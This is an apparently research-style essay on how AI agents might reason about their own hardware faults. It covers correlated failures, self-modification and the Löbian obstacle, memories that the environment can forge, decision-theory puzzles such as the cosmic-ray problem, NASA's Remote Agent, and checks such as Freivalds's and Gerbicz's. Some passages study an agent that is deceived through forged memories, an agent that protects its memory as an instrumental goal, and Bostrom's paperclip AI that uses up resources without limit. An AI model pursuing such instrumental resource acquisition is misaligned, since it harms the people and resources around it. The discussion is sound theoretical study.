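The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The table keeps the million parts and the chance of a first fault, 10⁻⁹ per modification, but varies how often a second fault accompanies the first.

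| Share of faults that come with a second | Chance of disaster per modification | Over a billion modifications |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 in 2 billion |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻¹¹ | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% |
| All | 10⁻⁹ | 63% |

If even one fault in a million is accompanied by a second, the risk is 2,000 times what it would be if faults were independent. The actual share is probably often much larger, because many of the measured faults affected every core of a processor or flipped two memory bits at once. A proof that a program survives any one wrong instruction is still correct, but it doesn't cover these cases.

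Shared causes of failure make a chain of modifications safer but backup parts less reliable. If each of a billion modifications has a one in a billion chance of failing, and all the failures would come from one shared cause, the chain also has a one in a billion chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 63%. The agent can't tell from p alone which failures share a cause, so it needs a fault model that lists which parts can fail together.

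This considerably weakens Yudkowsky's method of reaching 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The arithmetic is sound, but at such small probabilities the result depends almost entirely on the chance of some fault outside the model, and nobody could justify putting that chance near 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The same objection applies to his critic's statistics, which also assume independent samples and are computed on the same hardware. Much weaker guarantees would still be valuable. For example, a risk of about 10⁻¹¹ per modification would keep the total risk of a billion modifications at about 1%.

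### Trust in proofs and in goals

The 2013 paper was mainly about a different difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent that reasons by logic could trust its successors if it could prove that whatever they conclude is true. Löb's theorem says that if a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. A consistent system therefore can't prove this conditional for any S it can't prove, so it can't certify its own proofs in general. An agent can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but if each generation needs weaker axioms than the last, they eventually become too weak to be useful. This problem concerns trust in a proof system, so it would arise even on a computer that never made an error, and solving it would not prevent hardware errors such as flipped bits.

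Ordinary logic is monotonic, so new information never overturns a proved conclusion. But an agent that learns its processor was defective should withdraw conclusions it reached on that processor, even those it had recorded as proved. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his construction relied on monotonicity and did not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

An agent also needs its later versions to want the same things. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace either their decision rule or their utility function at any step. It concludes that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges those effects by its current utility function. For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one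 that always returns 1. If it judges the future by its current function, it has no reason to make the change, because its successor would stop trying to win.

The agent in this model gets exactly the successor it selects. Everitt and colleagues also assume that its self-modifications do not affect what it expects to observe, which they call reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A hardware error can produce a different successor from the one the agent selected. For example, an agent could have every reason to keep its utility function and still lose it to a fault while copying itself.

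Orseau and Ring formalise this. In one version of their embedded framework, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs. The agent can try to predict how the two will differ, which AIXI can't do even in principle. But no learner does well in every such environment. For any agent that learns from rewards, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

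### Memories the environment can change

An agent needs to trust its past as well as its future, because it acts on records left by earlier computations. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring examine this problem on its own. Their agents have unlimited computing power and code that nothing can alter, but the environment writes the agent's entire memory after every step. It may faithfully add the latest action and observation to the record, or it may write anything else.

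An agent can provably recognise some false memories. If its decision rule is deterministic, it can go through its record and work out what it would have done at each point. If the record contains an action it would not have taken, someone or something has altered the record.

The second theorem shows that this check guarantees little. Suppose the environment leaves the agent's memory intact for ten steps, then deletes the last five and changes the final observation that remains. The altered record contains no action taken in response to that observation, so every recorded action still fits the agent's decision rule. The environment can repeat this forever. After 1,000 steps, it has altered the memory 100 times, and the agent remembers only about 500 steps.

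A reliable watch would reveal the missing time, so the environment would have to invent whole histories of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that the environment can do this indefinitely to some agents. One example is an agent that aims only to predict its next observation. In simple environments, it eventually predicts perfectly and settles into behaviour that a program can compute. The environment can then alternate the agent's memory between a past of seeing only 0s and a past of seeing only 1s, filling in the actions the agent would have taken in each.

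A knowledge-seeking agent, which acts to rule out as many hypotheses as it can, seems harder to deceive. If its actions were predictable, it would never try certain alternatives, so it could not distinguish two worlds that differ only in what those alternatives lead to. Earlier work showed that such an agent does learn to distinguish them, so its actions can't remain predictable. An environment that must predict those actions to forge a history can therefore deceive the agent only a finite number of times. Orseau and Ring note a gap in this argument, because the environment might be able to turn a real history into a convincing false one without predicting anything.

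They also prove that alterable memory can make random behaviour better than any deterministic rule. For example, an environment with two actions might keep resetting the agent's memory to the same state, record which action the agent takes in that state, and afterwards reward only the other action. A deterministic agent sees the same memory each time, repeats its action and never gets the reward, while an agent that tosses a coin gets it about half the time.

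An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which environments could have produced it. It can't even be sure how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose giving a memory state m the probability

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t:\,U(q)_t=m}\gamma_t$$

Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, and the inner sum runs over every time t at which q would produce the memory m. The factor γ_t gives less weight to later times, and Γ is the total of these factors. Without this discount, the sum over endless time might not be finite. An environment that always produces m contributes its full weight, while one that produces m only once contributes a small fraction of its weight.

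When the agent also acts, it faces a regress. To choose an action, it must predict its later choices, but those depend on what its later self will believe about the past, including the present choice. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over all the action sequences the agent could have taken. They suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign probabilities to those sequences.

### A small secure memory

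Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from these results that an agent can't always know whether something has changed its memory. He writes that the situation seems hopeless for an agent whose whole memory can be changed, and suggests a more realistic case in which the agent has a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor alter, and a much larger vulnerable one.

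The secure part would hold keys for message authentication codes, which are short tags that the agent computes from a record and a secret key. Someone who changes the record without having the key is very unlikely to produce the right tag. A random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. An ordinary checksum also detects most accidental changes, but a forger can compute a new one.

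A tag alone would not prevent the deletion of recent memories, because an old record comes with a valid old tag. The agent could prevent this by also keeping a step counter in secure memory, which serves as the reliable watch. Orseau and Ring had considered encryption and pointed out that it works, at best, only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory. Hibbard's proposal avoids the worst cases by assuming that the environment cannot access a small part of the memory. He adds that protecting this part would become an instrumental action, one the agent takes because it serves whatever other goals it has.

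Authentication shows that a record hasn't changed since the agent stored it, but the record may already have been wrong. If Rowhammer changes a plan's score from 0.2 to 0.97 before the agent computes the tag, the wrong score will pass every later check. The processor that computes the tags may also be defective. Google's faulty core could decrypt data it had encrypted incorrectly, and a core with a similar fault could accept its own incorrect tags while healthy cores rejected them.

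### Whether trusting the past requires physics

The agents that Orseau and Ring describe could simulate any computable physics in full detail, yet they cannot detect some changes to their memories because they lack evidence. If a true history and a false one leave exactly the same memory, the agent cannot use a physical theory to determine which one happened, although the theory may make one more probable. A watch, a protected key or a copy on another machine helps because it gives the agent a record that the same fault or forger is less likely to have changed.

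A fault model is enough to use such records. It might state how often stored bits change, which bits tend to change together, and which memory an attacker can write to. This seems adequate for accidental damage. The theorems use environments designed to deceive one particular agent, whereas the errors caused by cosmic rays aren't chosen to create a false history that fits an agent's decision rule. The harder results matter mainly when something intelligent has access to the memory.

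Hibbard's secure memory must be impossible for the environment to read or change. Memory can meet this requirement in an abstract model of the machine but fail it on the physical hardware. A timing leak could reveal the key, and Rowhammer could change the counter. Whoever decides which memory counts as secure has to know about these effects.

On a fixed machine, the designers can test the hardware and include the results in the agent's fault model. An agent that moves its successors to new kinds of hardware can't rely on that model. It must either get a new one from people who have tested the new hardware or investigate that hardware on its own.

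## What possible hardware faults change in planning and choice

An agent that allows for hardware errors when it acts usually has to decide which results are worth checking. But if the agent treats its own actions as evidence about its hardware, even a tiny chance of a fault can lead it to make a bad choice.

### The cosmic ray problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that must take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a vanishingly small chance of making the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If the agent learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a check-up.

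An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can miss the seemingly obvious choice of taking the $100. EDT rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Suppose the agent is sure that it would take the $1 if no ray interfered. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had struck, so the agent values that option at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. If it is instead sure that it would take the $100, then taking the $1 would mean that a ray had struck, so it values that option at $1 − $1,000 = −$999 and takes the $100. Either belief makes itself true, and an agent that is sure it would take the $1 gives up about $99 every time.

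Experience won't correct the unlucky belief, because this agent rarely takes the $100, and whenever it does, a ray has struck and it loses $900.

This idea has earlier versions. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider an agent that takes its best action only if a cosmic ray strikes. Taking that action would imply a strike, after which the agent would pay a large sum for a reset, so evidential reasoning may rate the best action below a worse one. *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes a passage from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) about someone with safe habits who crosses a street despite the danger because cosmic rays have disrupted those habits.

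The agent must know itself extremely well to fall into this trap. Let ε be the chance of a ray and q the agent's probability that it would take the $100 if no ray interfered. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{ray} \mid \text{takes 100}) = \frac{\varepsilon(1-q)}{\varepsilon(1-q) + (1-\varepsilon)q}$$

The table takes ε to be one in a trillion. The $1 is worth almost exactly $1 in every row.

| q | Chance of a ray, given that the agent takes $100 | Value of taking $100 | Choice |
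|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in a trillion | $100 | $100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | $99 | $100 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 9% | $9 | $100 |
| 10⁻¹² | 50% | −$400 | $1 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 99% | −$890 | $1 |

The agent takes the $100 as long as q is at least about nine times the chance of a ray. Real agents mispredict themselves for ordinary reasons, such as later thinking of something they had overlooked. If that happens even once in a million choices, taking the $100 is only weak evidence of a ray, and the expected cost of the check-up is a tenth of a cent.

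### Verdicts and objections

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent rates an action by what it causes. To evaluate taking the $100, the agent imagines doing so and leaves unchanged everything the action doesn't cause. Its choice can't cause a ray to strike, so the expected cost of the check-up is the same for both amounts, and taking the $100 is worth $99 more.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. If the function's output is "take $100", the agent gets $100 unless a ray strikes, in which case it gets $1 and a bill for $1,000. The expected values in dollars are

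$$V(100) = 100 - 1099\varepsilon, \qquad V(1) = 1 - 901\varepsilon$$

so deciding on the $100 is better whenever ε is below one half. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if someone told a CDT or FDT agent that it only ever takes the $100 when a ray hits it, the agent would ignore the warning, take the $100 and prove it false.

CDT and FDT would disagree if rays were common. Suppose ε, the chance that a ray reverses the agent's choice, is 60%. An FDT agent decides on the $1, because it will then probably end up with the $100. A CDT agent that compares physical movements prefers the movement that takes the $100, even though deciding on that movement will usually fail to produce it. It can avoid this mistake by comparing decisions instead. An agent with unreliable hardware should therefore treat its options as attempts, although the difference is negligible at realistic error rates.

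*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post that reworks the dilemmas from the FDT paper, interprets the ray this way. The agent decides on one amount, finds itself taking the other, and realises what happened. The post finds that trying for the $100 is better if rays strike less than half the time. An evidential agent would agree, because its decision is not evidence that a ray will strike afterwards. The trap comes back if the ray strikes before the decision and alters the reasoning behind it, since the agent may then be unable to tell a healthy decision from a corrupted one.

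Philosophers have also tried to repair EDT. Ellery Eells argued in his "tickle defence" that an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence its action would give it. This helps here only if a fault leaves a trace the agent can notice. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose an action that still looks best when it assumes it has decided on that action. In the cosmic ray problem, choosing either amount passes this test, so the test can't rule out taking the $1.

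EDT has the same weakness even when the hardware is perfect. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemmas, an honest and reliable predictor writes to a homeowner to ask for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner will refuse. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, although paying does not affect whether it has any. Neither Eells's defence nor Jeffrey's test prevents this. Changing how the agent evaluates actions is a better remedy than stopping it from considering faults.

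An FDT agent must suppose a mathematical falsehood when it considers what would happen if a function that returns $100 returned $1 instead. The referee report *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that there is no good account of how to do this, since in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. It also disputes that FDT agents do better overall, because the answer depends on how one measures success. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of an account of such suppositions is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. The cosmic ray problem gives no reason to accept that drawback, because CDT already gets the right answer.

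*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there is no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process implements. A processor that gets one addition in a million wrong could be adding badly or computing a slightly different function perfectly. The distinction matters if an agent wants to know which other machines will decide as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working on the same sum, and they allow that a ray could make one of them err. They think this possibility weakens the connection between the two but does not eliminate it.

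Suppose two identical agents in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cooperating, because both agents run the same function. If a fault independently reverses each agent's action with probability ε, the expected advantage of choosing to cooperate is (1 − 2ε) × $999,000. If ε is one in a trillion, faults reduce that advantage by about two millionths of a dollar.

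### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows exactly what it will do cannot use conditional probability to evaluate the alternatives, because the probability of an outcome given an action it will certainly not take is 0/0, which is undefined. Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) reply that no agent should be that certain, since a cosmic ray could always change its action. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem to answer this defence. Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion from a puzzle about an agent that reasons by logical proof.

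The agent can take $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, because in logic an if-statement about something that doesn't happen counts as true. The agent can itself prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

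Doubt about the hardware often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still apply the same argument to the case it considers 95% likely. Even if doubt makes the agent give every action some probability, it may still have absurd expectations about what would happen if it took some of them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that it would then be insane and much else would go wrong. They write that if this belief is why the agent always goes left, its reasoning has failed.

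The two problems have different causes. The proof-based agent's belief about the $10 is true only because it never takes the $10. The evidential agent's belief about the $100 is an accurate statistical estimate. But both agents judge an option by the strange circumstances in which they would take it, when they should judge it by what it would ordinarily bring.

Deliberate randomness is a better way for an agent to learn about its options than waiting for hardware faults. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), a reader suggests giving every action an infinitesimal probability. Garrabrant replies that this is exploration, since the agent must sometimes take the $10, and that uncertainty without exploration would be worse because nothing would justify it. A random bit that affects only the choice lets an undamaged agent find out what the other option is worth,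 whereas an agent that learns only from cosmic rays also sees the results of damage.

Exploration also has drawbacks. An agent that tries everything may eventually do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer can read his character. The guard might get away with a random theft because the employer couldn't foresee it, but the employer would never hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

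Demski and Garrabrant use the money puzzle to show that the theory of choice is still confused. They don't expect real machines to fail at such choices. An agent can safely keep a hardware error rate in its model as long as it doesn't attribute every alternative action to hardware failure.

### When a result is worth checking

Ordinary planning needs only the standard definition of expected utility, which *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives as the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states that produce them. Suppose acting on a wrong result would cost L, and a check that costs c lowers the chance of doing so by Δp. The check is worthwhile if

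$$\Delta p \cdot L > c$$

Here Δp is the amount by which the check lowers the probability of an uncaught fault, which may be much less than the probability that a fault occurs. A check that catches 90% of faults removes 90% of the risk, but running the computation again removes none if the second run repeats the same mistake.

Suppose an agent makes a low-stakes choice, such as a delivery van's route, where a wrong choice costs $10. If the chance of a hardware error is one in a billion, even a perfect check saves only a hundred-millionth of a dollar on average. A second run that costs a thousandth of a cent would therefore cost a thousand times as much as it saves.

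Suppose a company will commit $10 billion based on one calculation, and the chance that a hidden processor defect has corrupted it is 3 in 100 million. The expected loss is $300. Repeating the calculation on a different machine for $50 is worthwhile if it would catch 99% of such errors, because that reduces the expected loss by $297. A second such check could save at most the remaining $3, so the company should stop after one.

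The same company probably has far more reason to doubt its forecasts than its processors. If there is a 5% chance that its model of the market is badly wrong, and the whole sum depends on that model, lowering the chance to 4.9% is worth $10 million. This supports the view that a detailed hardware model is a poor use of an agent's time. But the argument is about how much effort to spend, and at these stakes one inexpensive hardware check is still worthwhile.

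The calculation can go wrong if the agent's choice affects the hardware. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* warns that the states in a decision table must be independent of the actions. In its example, a student treats passing and failing an exam as fixed states and finds that not studying is better in both. An agent makes the same mistake if it treats "the processor works" as a fixed state while choosing how hard to run the processor. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat because some actions need more computation than others. They think a causal model could probably represent this but say it isn't yet obvious how.

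### Whether an agent would ever stop checking

The rule gives a stopping point only if the agent loses something it values by checking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Bostrom argues that a reasonable agent would never be completely sure it had succeeded, because it has only uncertain evidence from its senses. It would keep making paperclips after the first million, because each one would make success slightly more probable and the agent would lose nothing it values. It might eventually use up enormous resources.

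Hardware errors strengthen one step of this argument. The agent computes its count of paperclips, so even with perfect cameras, its doubt about the count can't fall below the chance of a hardware fault. In the rule above, the cost c is zero and Δp is never quite zero, so every further check is worthwhile.

A narrower goal doesn't by itself limit how much an AI does. Bostrom considers an AI that wants between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. It could still keep recounting them and build whatever equipment would make the count more reliable. He also considers an AI that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. That AI has no need to raise its chance of success further, but the first such plan might not be modest.

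Diminishing returns are a better answer, provided the agent accounts for the resources its checks use. If the initial chance of failure is one in a million, each check removes 90% of the remaining doubt, and each check uses resources worth a trillionth of the value of success, then the first six checks are worthwhile and the seventh is not. If each check used only a millionth of those resources, just six more would be worthwhile. But if checks used nothing the agent valued, it would never stop checking. The reply therefore depends on designers giving the agent some other use for its resources or some penalty for using them. Bostrom allows for this by making an exception for goals that penalise excessive effects on the world.

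Common-cause failures make the problem worse. Once repeated counts on one kind of machine have removed all the doubt they can, an agent with free resources has a reason to build different machines and count again. Faults can also give it a reason to stop, because a check that is more likely to destroy paperclips through some error than to reveal a shortage makes success less likely. An agent that wants "at least a million" could get around this by making spares, but one with a fixed range has less room for them.

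The limits of computer arithmetic might end the process by accident. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can't distinguish a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so an agent that stores its chance of success in that format would see no gain from further checks. If it stored its chance of failure instead, it could represent values down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so designers shouldn't rely on this limit. Bostrom's argument is sound for an agent with one goal and free resources, but it doesn't apply to every agent that doubts its hardware.

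### A planner that modelled its own spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, a planning program with an explicit model of its own machinery. It controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a week. Its planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, its executive issued the commands, and its diagnosis system, Livingstone, worked out what condition the hardware was in.

Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak described Livingstone's method in 1996. The model lists the modes each part can be in, such as open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed for a valve. It states in simple terms what each mode implies, for example that nothing flows through a closed valve, and gives the likelihood of each kind of failure. Livingstone compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings. If they conflict, it searches for the most probable combination of modes that would explain the readings.

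Suppose a sensor reports that a power switch is off, but two other readings show that the instrument powered through that switch is drawing current and responding to commands. Either the sensor has failed, or the switch is off and the other two readings are false. If each failure is independent and has a one in a thousand chance, one faulty sensor is about a thousand times more probable than two false readings. Livingstone can infer that the sensor has probably failed without representing the sensor's internal workings, so Livingstone's model is a fault model and not a physical simulation.

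During the flight test, engineers simulated several failures. Remote Agent made a new plan when a camera appeared to be stuck on, and it reset an electronics unit that had stopped communicating. It attributed a false reading to a sensor rather than to the device. When a thruster appeared to be stuck closed, it switched to a way of steering that didn't need it. This is good evidence that a short list of modes and failures can support useful plans, though the engineers chose failures that the model could represent.

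The model covered equipment such as the engine, thrusters, camera, power switches and sensors. It did not include possible faults in the processor and memory that ran Remote Agent, or in Remote Agent's own code. NASA protected the computer with a radiation-hardened processor and separate fault-protection software that could switch the experiment off.

The one serious unplanned failure came from Remote Agent's own software, which its design assumed would work. On 18 May it failed to shut down the probe's ion engine on schedule. Engineers traced the fault to two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. The executive's code lacked a lock that would have stopped one thread from interfering at the wrong moment, so each thread ended up waiting for the other. The error had never appeared in extensive ground tests. The team prepared a fix but didn't upload it, because the fault seemed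 very unlikely to recur in the short run that remained. On 21 May Remote Agent completed the rest of its test objectives.

The processor ran the program correctly, so a model of its circuits would not have revealed the mistake. Physical timing determined which thread acted first, but the code allowed either order. Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had checked a different part of the executive, not the code that failed, with SPIN, a tool that explores the orders in which threads can run. They found five errors, one of them very similar to the error that later stopped Remote Agent in flight.

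## Checks that catch hardware errors without a model of the physics

Livingstone needed a list of the ways each part of the spacecraft could fail. An agent can sometimes do without such a list by testing its results directly. This is the most practical argument against detailed hardware models, because some tests catch errors from almost any cause and take far less computation than repeating the work.

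### Checking the finished result

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may miscopy it, the processor may briefly make errors, the network may change some bits, and either computer may crash. Saltzer and colleagues recommend one check at the end instead of a separate guard at every step. The receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum and sends it to the first computer, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If they differ, the program starts again. This check catches damage from any of these causes, and from causes the designer did not anticipate.

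"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from MIT, where a network checked data on each link between gateways, the computers that join one local network to another. Programmers assumed that this made the network reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway began to swap two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on, which corrupted some of an operating system's source files. Their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings. A fault model can likewise leave out the part of the hardware that fails.

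The lower levels still matter for speed. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 1,000 messages arrives complete only about once in 23,000 attempts, so resending the whole file after each failure would take far too long. A final check is practical only if the hardware is fairly reliable, but the hardware doesn't have to be perfect.

The copying program can compare its result with the original file. A calculation has no original, so the agent has to check its result for a property that the right answer must have and a wrong one would probably lack.

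### Freivalds's check of a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices A and B. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a claimed product C with only about 3n²:

1. Pick a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
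2. Compute Br, then multiply A by the result to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic. Suppose that

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&58\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50, but a fault has flipped the bit worth 8. There are four possible choices of r.

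| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 58) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 101) | fails |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof that a wrong product passes the check at most half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Fix every entry of the random vector r except the k-th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The check rejects C whenever Dr has a nonzero entry, so a wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and all of m independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.

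Freivalds' algorithm checks whether a matrix C equals the product AB by comparing A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random vector of zeros and ones. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds with independently chosen vectors take about 0.6% as many multiplications as computing the product by the standard method, and they miss an error with a probability of less than one in a million. This bound is the same whether the error came from a stray particle, a defective circuit or a software bug, because the proof makes no assumption about why C is wrong.

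The guarantee is even stronger when the entries of r come from a larger set. *Maverick* (2026), which covers delegating a language model's calculations to an untrusted machine, uses remainders modulo a large prime, so a wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most one divided by that prime. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that use 8-bit integers, where there is no rounding to affect the comparison.

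### Checksums in AI calculations

Most training uses floating-point numbers. Because of rounding, the two sides of the comparison rarely match exactly, so the check has to tolerate small differences. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested Freivalds's check on 32-bit numbers, and the check never detected a single wrong entry whose error was below the tolerance.

Engineers have addressed the same problem with algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984. In its simplest form, ABFT is Freivalds's check with every entry of r set to 1, so the program compares the row sums of C with A times the row sums of B. A fixed vector needs no random numbers, but the check loses Freivalds's guarantee because errors of +3 and −3 in the same row always cancel. If the program also checks column sums, it can locate a single error. In the example above, the sums of the second row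 and second column of C are both 8 too high, so the program can correct the error by subtracting 8 from the entry where they meet.

The right tolerance for a checksum is hard to set at the precision that AI training uses. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) explains that the classical formula works only if Ku is at most 0.01, where K is the number of terms in each sum and u is the relative size of a rounding error. With 4,096 terms, Ku is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but about 32 for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with only seven fraction bits. Ma and colleagues therefore computed checksums in 32-bit precision on their 15 faulty machines, but according to Khosla's summary, the checksums missed the corruption on 14 of the machines. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputation may be the best way to detect such errors, and suggested running a spare copy of the training job that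 repeats a different machine's work at each step.

Khosla set a tolerance for bfloat16 by measuring about 80 million row checks on correct products, aiming for one false alarm per million products. The check then caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of the 600 samples with flips in the three lowest fraction bits. Those flips change a value by at most about 3%, so many may be harmless. *ReaLM* (2025) studies which errors a language model can tolerate and starts a recovery only for the rest.

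The check's own code can also fail. Khosla found that simply comparing the difference between the two sums with the tolerance had missed some of the worst corruption, because the difference was no longer a finite number.

In *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) avoid some of the rounding by checking each product at 32 bits, before the GPU rounds it to 16. On the language model Llama-2-7B, their method removed more than 99% of the damage from 2,048 flipped bits in one type of layer. The routine check took 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds and the multiplications took 0.35 to 12.47, so checking the smallest products took longer than computing them.

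They also found that how well the check works depends on the size of the errors. When they wrote errors into finished matrix products, the method repaired every one. When they injected faults into the running sums inside the GPU, the errors were often only 2% to 9% as large as a typical entry, and the method repaired just 55% of them with the same settings. After they measured those errors and adjusted the settings, it repaired all of them. They had to experiment on the hardware to learn how large its errors would be, though they never modelled its transistors.

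Checksums do not directly suit steps other than matrix products. *FT-Transformer* (2025) protects some of these steps by restricting values to a plausible range. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) introduces a single checksum for a whole attention layer, including a nonlinear step. The checksum adds 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

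### A check built into the search for primes

In some long calculations, every step uses the previous result, so one error corrupts every later step. Repeating such a calculation to check it doubles the computing time. In 2017 Robert Gerbicz proposed a check that needs much less computation, for tests that repeatedly square a number and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed N.

Let u₀ be the starting number and uₜ the number after t squarings. The program takes every L-th number and multiplies them together:

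$$d_t = u_0\,u_L\,u_{2L}\cdots u_{tL} \pmod N$$

It can obtain the next product in two ways:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t\,u_{(t+1)L} = u_0\,d_t^{\,2^L} \pmod N$$

The first way multiplies the old product by the newest number. The second squares the old product L times, which turns each factor into the next one in the list (u₀ becomes u_L, u_L becomes u_{2L}, and so on), and then multiplies the result by u₀.

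For instance, let N be 101, u₀ be 3 and L be 2. The sequence is 3, 9, 81, 97, 16. The product of the first two saved numbers, 3 and 81, is 41 modulo 101. Multiplying 41 by 16 gives 50, and so does multiplying 3 by 41⁴. If a fault had turned 97 into 96, the next number would have been 25 instead of 16. Multiplying 41 by 25 gives 15, which doesn't match the 50 from the second calculation.

Squaring the product takes L steps, so the program does it rarely. Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking* describes a version with L set to 2,000. This version compares the two products once every 4 million squarings and goes back to an earlier saved number if they differ. The check adds only about 0.1% to the running time. It can miss errors in the last 2,000 squarings, but it would miss an earlier error only by a very unlikely coincidence.

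Gerbicz's method works only for calculations with a suitable structure. The Lucas–Lehmer test that GIMPS had used subtracts 2 after every squaring, which breaks the identity the method relies on. For that test GIMPS had only a weaker check, which had a 50% chance of detecting errors made since the previous check, according to GIMPS's *New features in Version 29.3 of prime95.exe*. GIMPS could use Gerbicz's method only because it adopted a different primality test in 2018. An agent could likewise choose whichever of two ways of calculating the same thing is easier to check.

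### Certificates and small checkers

A program can also return a certificate, which is evidence for its answer that a small separate program can check. For example, 47 × 178,481 is a certificate that 8,388,607 is not prime. Anyone can check it with one multiplication, and it is just as convincing if a defective computer found it.

A certificate that p is prime can consist of a number a and the prime factors of p − 1. The checker confirms that a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and that a^((p−1)/q) leaves a different remainder for every listed prime q. For p = 7, the certificate can be a = 3 and the primes 2 and 3, which are the prime factors of 6. When divided by 7, 3⁶ leaves remainder 1, while 3³ leaves 6 and 3² leaves 2. The powers of 3 therefore go through six different remainders before they repeat, which could not happen if 7 were not prime.

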